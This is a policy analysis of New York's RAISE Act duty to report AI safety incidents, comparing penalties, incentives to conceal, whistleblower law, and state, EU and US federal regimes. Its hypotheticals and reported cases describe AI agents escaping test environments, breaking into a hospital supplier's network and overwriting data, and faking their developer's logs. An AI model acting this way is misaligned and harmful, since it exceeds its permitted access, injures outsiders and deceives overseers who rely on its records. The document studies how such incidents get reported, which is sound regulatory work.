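Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but all four grounds for a penalty apply only to a "large frontier developer". The start-up with $80 million in revenue therefore owes no penalty under section 1427 if it ignores the deadline.

The 2025 bill's duties and penalties both covered only large developers. The amendment created a gap by extending the duty to report to smaller companies without extending the penalty. This gap seems to come from California's law, which also fines only large developers.

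There is a case for sparing small companies. A $1 million fine would be 1.25% of the start-up's revenue, and a young company might spend too much time worrying about paperwork. But a court can already adjust the fine to the severity of the violation, and how much harm a model can do depends on its training, not its owner's income. A start-up with few security staff may also be more likely than a big laboratory to lose its model weights.

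The state might also be able to use Section 63(12) against a start-up that repeatedly hides incidents. It is a crime in New York to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, so the start-up takes a greater legal risk by sending DIGIT a dishonest report than by sending nothing.

A company that grows could face a penalty for an incident it failed to report while it was small. If the start-up hides an incident in November 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, the attorney general could argue that it is still failing to report. The start-up would answer that it missed its deadline while it was small and that the Act attached no penalty to that. It isn't clear who would win, so a company about to pass $500 million in revenue should file any reports it has left out.

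### The separate penalty for not registering

The one penalty that DIGIT can impose without a lawsuit is for problems with disclosure statements, not incidents. Under section 1428, the office can charge a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its required disclosure statement or correct false information in it. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing. It can also collect any share of its costs that the developer hasn't paid.

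At that rate, an unregistered company would owe $365,000 after a year, and after 1,000 days it would owe as much as the maximum penalty for one concealed incident.

The two penalties can overlap. A disclosure statement is arguably one of the documents a developer must "transmit" under the Act, so the attorney general could sue under section 1427 over the same failure to register. The penalty in section 1428 is expressly in addition to any other.

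### Lawsuits under other laws

A person injured by a frontier model can't sue the developer for failing to report, because section 1427 creates no private right of action. They can still sue on other grounds. Section 1424, in the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026), adds the Act's duties to those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies.

Hiding an incident could cost a developer far more than the fine. If the developer of the warehouse agent hides the first broken arm, and a month later the agent breaks a second worker's arm in the same way, that worker could sue for negligence and use the unreported incident as evidence that the company already knew of the danger. If several warehouses had used the agent in the meantime, there could be several such cases.

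Section 1427 also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. In the warehouse case, the developer might blame the worker's employer for disabling an emergency switch. That might reduce the damages, but it is a weak defense against a claim that the developer failed to report the incident, because the duty to report doesn't depend on whose fault the incident was. However, if the developer could attribute the injury entirely to the disabled switch, it might argue that the loss of control hurt nobody and so never had to be reported.

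### When concealment pays

A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of reporting an incident with the expected cost of hiding it. The cost of reporting, D, includes lawyers' time, answering any questions from DIGIT and the attorney general, the risk of a leak, and any penalty for other violations that the report reveals, since the Act has no safe harbour.

Hiding the incident costs nothing unless someone discovers it. If that happens, the company pays a fine, F, and suffers a further loss, L, from lawsuits, lost customers, departing staff and more suspicious regulators. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected cost of hiding the incident is p(F + L), and concealment pays when

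p(F + L) < D

The Act caps F at $1 million for a first violation. The values of p, L and D in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes. Dollar amounts in the table are in millions.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Further loss (L) | Cost of reporting (D) | Expected cost of hiding, $1 million fine | Expected cost of hiding, $10 million fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
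| 10% | 20 | 5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Hide, with either fine |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | Hide with the smaller fine, report with the larger |
| 30% | 20 | 5 | 6.3 | 9.0 | Report, with either fine |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 25.05 | 25.5 | Hide, with either fine |
| 20% | 500 | 50 | 100.2 | 102.0 | Report, with either fine |

The larger fine changes the decision only in the second row. With a further loss of $20 million and a reporting cost of $5 million, it does so only if the chance of discovery is between about 17% and 24%. When more money is at stake, neither fine matters much. In the fourth row, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for reporting to be cheaper.

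For a company with no reputation to protect and no lawsuits to fear, L would be zero, and the fine would be its only financial reason to report. If reporting cost it $5 million and the chance of discovery were 10%, only a fine above $50 million would make it report. Even the 2025 bill's cap for a first violation was far below that.

The formula overstates how strongly section 1427 deters companies from hiding incidents, because it assumes that discovery leads to a fine. Few companies would need to destroy evidence. They could have a lawyer write a memorandum explaining why the event isn't a critical safety incident, and because the deception clause is vague, the memorandum might be right. The expected fine therefore also depends on the chance that a court finds the event reportable. If there is a 30% chance of discovery and a 40% chance that the court sides with the state, the expected fine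 is at most $120,000. A large developer could easily spend more than that on preparing and discussing the memorandum.

### Does reputation do the work?

One can accept all this and still defend small fines. A laboratory sells its models to banks, hospitals and governments that need to trust it, and a finding that it hid a dangerous failure could cost it contracts worth hundreds of times the fine. On this view, the fine mainly serves to give the attorney general a reason to sue. Her lawsuit would be public, unlike incident reports, and the publicity would damage the laboratory's business.

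The reaction to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this argument. California sued the company, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania was joining a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency and accountability from the company. Answering 15 states must be expensive in staff time alone.

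But OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role itself. Much of the reaction was to the hacking and the poor safeguards, and would have followed no matter how promptly the company had disclosed that role. The episode is better evidence that bad incidents hurt a company when people learn of them than that hiding them does. Another company might look at the lawsuit and the 15 states and decide to disclose less. New York's confidentiality rules partly reduce this worry, because a report to DIGIT should hurt a company much less than a public announcement, as long as the company trusts DIGIT to keep it private.

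A more basic problem is that damage to its reputation, like the fine, deters a company only if it expects to be caught. In the fourth row of the table, raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million adds $450,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident, while doubling the chance of discovery from 5% to 10% adds about $25 million.

Reputation also protects the public unevenly. It should matter a lot to a famous company with millions of customers. A developer that uses its best models only internally has fewer customers to lose, and an unknown start-up may have little reputation to protect and no fine to fear. The low caps on fines therefore seem a fairly minor weakness for well-known laboratories, where better detection would do more good than bigger fines, but they matter more for other developers.

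### How a concealed incident would come to light

Detection will depend heavily on the attorney general's new AI unit, ASSET, which must also enforce other laws. According to StateScoop, these include laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images, including those made with AI. ASSET will also write policy proposals and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office. Unlike harm to children, which has identifiable victims and angry parents, an incident hidden inside a laboratory may produce no complaint at all.

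The RAISE Act doesn't give ASSET or DIGIT a right to inspect a developer's logs. The attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but she first needs a reason to open one.

When an incident harms someone outside the company, the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did, and supply that reason. Journalists can also supply it by finding an incident through court papers, police statements or former employees, but they can't find out whether the developer reported it, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The exemption therefore protects a company that didn't report as well as one that did. Only the state can compare the news with DIGIT's files, and somebody there should do it routinely, which would take perhaps an hour a week.

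Finding one incident makes it easier to find others, as with the 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI. If a company hides three incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If investigators who discover one then ask for everything, the company has a 27% chance of having to answer for all three. If it had hidden only one, it would have a 10% chance of having to answer for it.

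None of this helps much with deception inside a laboratory. If an agent fakes its developer's logs without hurting anyone, there is no victim to complain, journalists have nothing to see, and only employees know about it.

### Employees as a source

An incident is much more likely to be discovered if many employees know about it. If 40 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would be 55%. These percentages are invented, and the decisions wouldn't be independent because colleagues influence one another. But the example suggests why a company that wanted to hide an incident would tell very few people, and why protecting employees may deter concealment more efficiently than raising fines.

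In September 2026, Attorney General James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. They can report anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1.com. She named no company and didn't limit the request to the RAISE Act. Her office can also enforce the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and can pursue hacking, fraud and breaches of privacy, including alleged violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A tip about stolen model weights could therefore be useful to her even if nobody had been injured and the developer had nothing to report to DIGIT.

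An anonymous report may not hide who made it. If five engineers saw the faked logs, their employer can guess which of them talked, and that engineer will want protection from dismissal.

The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, as Morrison Foerster points out in comparing it with California's law. An earlier print of the bill, S6953-A, on the New York State Senate's website, would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied even if the employer had complied with the law, and it would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. An employee who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000. The same print would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature dropped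 both provisions, two of the best ways to discover unreported incidents, from the next print, S6953-B, which passed in June 2025. The 2026 amendment therefore had no whistleblower protection to remove.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still forbids employers to retaliate against a worker who tells a supervisor or public body about something the worker reasonably believes violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

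The RAISE Act makes this older protection more useful. From 1 January 2027, hiding a critical safety incident violates a law, so an employee who reasonably believes their company has done so can tell DIGIT or the attorney general and rely on section 740. This should also apply at a start-up, which breaks the law by staying silent even though section 1427 attaches no fine. For events outside the definition, such as a theft of model weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone, the employee would generally have to show a reasonable belief in a specific danger to the public, which is harder.

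Under Section 740, workers must also generally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and a few other situations. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also doesn't explicitly protect safety researchers and testers who raise concerns as a routine part of their jobs. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) considers this protection important in AI laboratories, and warns that without it an employer may argue that these workers were merely doing their jobs and weren't whistleblowers. The engineer who finds the faked logs is quite likely to be in that position.

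Many of the people who would know about an incident don't work in New York. An engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California's law, which expressly protects some AI whistleblowers. That law leaves out most of the people who work at AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

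## Reporting the same event under other AI rules

A developer that has to report an incident to New York will often have to report it to other governments too. Suppose a developer with $12 billion in revenue is testing an AI agent over the last weekend of February 2027. The model behind the agent is already on sale in New York, California and Europe. The agent leaves its test environment, gets into the network of a company that stores blood-test results for hospitals, and overwrites part of a database. A hospital in Boston can't see its results for nine hours. A doctor there has to prescribe without them, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage.

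By 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the laboratory's engineers have traced the intrusion to their agent and know about the patient. Every deadline below runs from that moment.

In New York this probably counts as a loss of control resulting in bodily injury, since the agent acted outside its limits and nobody stopped it in time. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that the doctor's decision caused the injury, but not reporting the incident for that reason would be risky. The report would be due at DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.

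### California and Illinois

Davis Polk notes that California's SB 53 uses the same criteria as the RAISE Act, so the event counts as an incident in California if it does in New York. The laboratory would have to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, by Tuesday 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That would apply here if the hospital were still treating patients without their results on Monday morning. New York has nearly the same rule, so one call to the authorities in Boston should meet both states' requirements.

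In practice, the laboratory would probably send California its report on Thursday too. DIGIT can share New York's copy with other governments, so waiting would do little to keep the incident secret. The best reason to wait is accuracy. The engineers are unlikely to know after three days why the agent left its test environment, but they may know after 15. A company that files two reports also has to keep them consistent.

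If the laboratory doesn't report the event, it could owe up to $1 million in California, on top of New York's fine. The California attorney general has to sue for the money, and as in New York, only large developers are liable.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no report made under it seems to have become public. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The best public evidence of how California applies the definition is the official's statement in August that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. If the summary shows no incidents for a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems, it will be hard to argue that the definition New York copied is broad enough.

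Illinois has become the third state to pass such a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. It defines a critical safety incident the same way the other two states do, so the hospital event should count there too, with the same doubts about what a loss of control is. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the three state laws cap fines at between $1 million and $3 million.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and defends their general approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for making developers publish their safety frameworks, but a weaker one for the incident reports, because the public can't read them.

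### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's reporting duty is broader than New York's in most respects and carries much larger fines. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. That threshold is a tenth of New York's, so a model that New York covers will almost always exceed it. The provider must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

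A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The patient's kidney damage is serious harm to health, so the event meets the EU definition. That definition depends on what happened to people and property, not on how the model behaved, so it doesn't matter whether the laboratory lost control of its agent. If a chatbot gave a nurse the wrong dose and a patient became seriously ill, the EU could require a report where New York would not. An agent that faked its developer's logs without hurting anyone would meet none of the EU definition's four outcomes, but New York's deception clause might cover it.

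The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, replaces the vague phrase "without undue delay" with fixed periods. A company that signs the code promises a first report within a period that depends on the type of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Deadline under the code | Date for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Wednesday 3 March |
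| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| Death | 10 days | Thursday 11 March, if the patient had died |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The agent broke into a company's network, so the laboratory has at most five days to report. It has only two if the disruption counts as "irreversible". The outage ended after nine hours, but the blood-test results may be permanently lost if there was no backup. The Commission's draft guidance on a separate duty in Article 73 interprets the same phrase, and according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), it gives the loss of patient data as an example of irreversible disruption. It also advises companies to send an initial report if they can't tell within two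 days. A cautious laboratory would therefore report to the AI Office on Wednesday, a day before its New York deadline. It would then have to send the office regular updates and a final report, which the RAISE Act doesn't require.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but relying on that exclusion would be a weak argument for the laboratory because the model is already on sale in Europe. The argument would be stronger for an unreleased model, although the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose in a hospital supplier's network is in real-world conditions, but nobody set it a test there, so a court could reasonably go either way. The laboratory also seems unlikely to succeed by arguing that the injury happened in Boston, because the definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to occur in Europe.

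Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the laboratory, 3% is $360 million, or 360 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Unlike New York's attorney general, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Missing one of the code's deadlines doesn't by itself break the Act, but a signatory that had promised to report sooner would struggle to argue that its delay wasn't "undue".

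A fine of this size can make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost a company $5 million, the chance of discovery is 10% and discovery would bring $20 million in other losses. Hiding the incident would cost an average of $2.1 million with New York's fine and $38 million with the European maximum. But if reporting would cost $50 million, the chance of discovery is 5% and the other losses are $500 million, hiding is cheaper even with the European maximum, at an average of $43 million.

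### Article 73 is a different duty

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as credit decisions, critical infrastructure and some medical care. Article 73 is easy to confuse with Article 55 because they share a definition of serious incidents and several deadlines. The draft guidance that Freshfields describes applies only to Article 73.

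The laboratory's agent is not a high-risk system, because it was an internal test and nobody had offered it for any of the uses the Act lists. Article 73 would apply if a hospital in Lyon had bought a triage system built on the laboratory's model, and the system had wrongly classed a patient as low risk. The system's provider would have to report to the French market surveillance authority within 15 days in most cases, 10 if the patient died, or 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital would have to tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. The laboratory might separately have to report to the AI Office under Article 55.

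New York could usefully copy one rule from Article 73. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the cause. Freshfields' examples include replacing the components involved, overwriting datasets and modifying logs. A laboratory whose agent has damaged a hospital database will want to shut down the test and rebuild the machines quickly. The RAISE Act does not require it to copy the logs first, and if the evidence is lost, nobody can later establish whether the agent deceived its developer.

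### What Washington asks for

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. But in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions in testing, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage promptly. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer, who describes both steps, mentions no statute or penalty behind the demand, and Michael does not appear to have published a process yet.

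The laboratory would therefore know that it should tell the federal government immediately, but not which official to tell, what form to use or how much detail to give. It would probably report anyway, since few companies want to anger a government that buys their products and can investigate them. Knowingly making a material false statement to federal officials is a crime, even in a voluntary report.

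The day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

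The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator, whether those limits define the task or preserve human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the agent need not affect anyone outside the company. The laboratory's agent probably caused a control incident as soon as it left its test environment, before it reached the blood-test company. New York would have no loss of control to investigate until the patient was hurt.

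A near miss is an event that wasn't a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent had found a route out but a monitor had stopped it from using the route, that would be a near miss, and the laboratory would learn where its defences were weak. According to Hoefer, the document provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

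The federal definition is narrower than New York's in one respect, because it covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If the agent had attacked the blood-test company because it read an instruction that a criminal had hidden on a web page, the agencies would not treat its actions as the cause of a control incident. New York might still count the event as a loss of control, since the laboratory had clearly lost control of the agent and a patient was injured. The distinction makes sense for engineers, because defending an agent against manipulation is a different problem from stopping it exceeding its task on its own, but it is less useful for deciding whether a patient's injury should be reported to a government.

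The agencies also recommend that developers prepare for such events by setting severity scores in advance, running drills, and opening a channel through which outsiders can report problems. The state laws don't require these steps. A reporting channel would have helped the blood-test company find a contact at the laboratory, which might otherwise have taken all weekend.

There is no penalty for ignoring any of this, and it is still unfinished. The agencies list a system of severity scores as future work. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users as further areas to work on.

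### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would make reporting to the federal government compulsory. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. Any loss of control of a frontier model would have to be reported, with or without an injury, so the laboratory would have the same duty to report whether the agent or the doctor had harmed the patient.

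The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The text omits New York's alternative starting point, a formal determination, so a company couldn't gain time by delaying one. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

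The penalties are much harsher than New York's. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If the laboratory reported 60 days late, it could owe up to $60 million, compared with $1 million under the better reading of the RAISE Act. The fines would apply to every frontier developer, including a start-up that New York requires to report but doesn't fine. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in to receive the reports could also ask a court to order compliance.

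The bill would also let the government act on what it learned. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying the order. New York has no equivalent power. One injured patient in Boston is far from a catastrophic risk, but the Secretary might step in if similar agents were still loose in the networks of several hospital suppliers.

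The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925 and, as of September, showed no action beyond its referral to House committees on 23 July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month, along with new language on containing models, after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

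### Replacing New York's report with a federal one

Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting duty (section 1422, subdivisions 8 to 10, in the text published by the New York State Senate). The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to New York.

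A developer can rely on a designated federal standard only after telling DIGIT that it intends to use it. New York then treats the developer as complying with the 72-hour and 24-hour duties to the extent that it meets that standard. The developer must send DIGIT a copy of each report the standard requires at the same time as it sends the report to the federal authorities. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates the RAISE Act. DIGIT must revoke the designation if the federal text later becomes too weak to qualify.

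DIGIT doesn't appear to have designated anything yet. In the spring Davis Polk pointed out that no federal standard for reporting AI incidents existed. The agencies' October document is now the obvious candidate. Being voluntary doesn't rule it out, because section 1422 accepts a guidance document that merely "states" standards. If DIGIT designated it, a developer that chose the federal route and then ignored the guidance would be breaking New York law.

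The document probably still doesn't qualify, because it covers a different set of events. If spies stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, New York would require a report, but there would be no control incident under the document because no agent had taken an uninstructed action. The same is true if a model helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon exactly as he asked. The document is stricter about agents that exceed their tasks, but it omits two of New York's four kinds of incident, or most of what they cover, so it is hardly equivalent. DIGIT could try to designate it for loss of control alone, since the words "to the extent" suggest that partial compliance is possible, but that would be a generous reading of a section that requires equivalence to the whole duty.

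It is also unclear why a developer would choose such a route. It would have to report control incidents that injured nobody, and New York could penalize it for breaking a commitment that had been voluntary. In return, it would avoid filing one state form. The route makes more sense for a binding federal law that developers have to obey anyway. The FRONTIER Act would very likely qualify, since its deadlines match New York's and its trigger is wider. However, its sponsors want it to displace the state laws altogether, which would leave no state duty to replace.

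### Should federal law override the states?

According to the summary from Trahan's office, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt (override) state law by prohibiting states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. The summary names the RAISE Act, SB 53 and SB 315 as the kind of statute the section is aimed at, so the word "new" apparently doesn't exempt a law already in force. General laws, laws protecting children and rules for companies that deploy or use AI would survive, so the patient in Boston should still be able to bring a negligence claim.

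Rep. Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and that Congress must keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation. The hospital event gives this some support, because the laboratory would be preparing reports for three states in the same week that its engineers were trying to find out what the agent had done. A federal office would also have better access to intelligence and could act across the whole country.

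State rules on incident reporting still differ little. The three states share a definition of an incident, and New York's form requires only a few sentences, so a company that has written one report has done most of the work for the others. The argument against a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if states began to adopt different triggers, because lawyers could then spend a lot of time comparing definitions of terms such as "loss of control".

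Opponents worry that federal law would take away state protections and put too little in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft by the same two representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group criticised it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill won over some of the critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the draft but welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the bill an improvement but still wanted critical changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

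On incident reporting alone, the FRONTIER Act would be good for New York. It would replace a state duty that misses most of the events of 2026 with a federal one that covers them, and the state's attorney general could opt in to read the reports and sue over missing ones. The bigger danger is in the changeover. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and the summary mentions no delay before pre-emption begins, so for up to six months developers might have no working duty to report to anyone in the United States. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal system opened. In the longer term, a future administration might leave the federal office without staff, and the states could no longer step in.

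Senator Jerry Moran has suggested a stand-alone bill on incident reporting, which he thinks would attract support from both parties and move faster, according to the trade news site PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. If such a bill did not override state law, New York's equivalence route would have its first use, because developers could report once to the federal government and send a copy to DIGIT.

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. Davis Polk says his executive order of December 2025 aims to check the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, partly through possible lawsuits. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state statute in court, but it can't repeal one. Unless Congress acts in the next few weeks or a judge intervenes, the RAISE Act's reporting duty will begin on 1 January, alongside the other rules that apply to the laboratory.

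| Rule | Does the hospital event count? | Whom to tell, and by when | Maximum cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably, as a loss of control that injured someone | DIGIT, by Thursday 4 March; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, for the same reason | Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday 16 March; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
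| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably, for the same reason | Illinois, once the law starts in 2027 | A cap in the same range as the other two states' |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, as serious harm to health | AI Office, without undue delay; under the code, by Saturday 6 March, or Wednesday 3 March if the disruption is irreversible | 3% of worldwide turnover ($360 million here) or €15 million, whichever is higher |
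| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the agent is not a high-risk system | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House task force's demand | Yes | Federal officials, immediately, though no process seems to exist yet | No stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes, as a control incident, even without the injury | The three agencies, voluntarily | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Yes, as a loss of control, even without the injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within 72 hours; police within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |

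## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Airlines, nuclear plants and medical device makers have reported failures to the US government for decades, which provides some evidence on what compulsory and voluntary reports achieve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine American industries, including these three, to see what AI regulators could borrow. The other six are pharmaceuticals, pesticides, cybersecurity, dams, railways and workplace safety.

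An incident reporting system can be described by seven features: its goal, who files and receives the reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to causing harm, whether the law compels anyone to report, who can learn the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. The goal shapes most of the others. A system can aim at learning, to prevent the same failure from happening again, or at accountability, to make someone answer for the harm. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine tend not to volunteer details that others could learn from. American aviation handles this by running two separate systems.

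### Airline accidents and serious incidents

After an accident, the aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. The rules are in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An accident means that someone died or was seriously injured, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged. Unlike the RAISE Act, the rules define their terms. A serious injury includes more than 48 hours in hospital, burns to over 5% of the body, and any fracture except a simple one of the fingers, toes or nose, so the warehouse worker's broken arm would clearly count.

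Operators must also immediately report certain incidents even if nobody was hurt. These include a fire in flight, the loss of more than half of the cockpit's displays, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and an aircraft or vehicle straying onto a runway and forcing someone to act immediately to avoid a collision. The rules define these near misses by what a crew can see or hear, so nobody has to estimate how much the event raised the risk of a crash. The RAISE Act's deception clause requires developers to make a similar judgment about catastrophic risk.

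The operator must preserve the wreckage, the recordings and all documents about the event until the NTSB takes or releases them. It files a written report within 10 days of an accident, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one. For an incident, it files a report only if the NTSB requests one.

Investigators then look for a cause. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight in January 2024, NTSB investigators determined that four bolts had been missing when the manufacturer delivered the aircraft. Eight people had minor injuries, so a rule that counted only deaths and serious injuries would not have covered the event, even though it endangered all 177 people on board.

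### Confidential reports to NASA

The other American system is voluntary and grew out of an airline's failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

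The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asking NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

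Anyone can file a report, though most come from pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may call the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the date-stamped strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. The most useful reports go into a database that anyone can search.

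NASA alerts organisations that can fix a hazard, such as airports and the FAA, but it can't order anyone to fix it. After one alert, FAA staff found that two charts showed different turn directions for aircraft waiting to land, and arranged a correction.

Reporters get two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains. The first is that the FAA won't use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. The second applies when the FAA learns of the same event in another way. Suppose a pilot crosses a runway without permission and a controller notices. The FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

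- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

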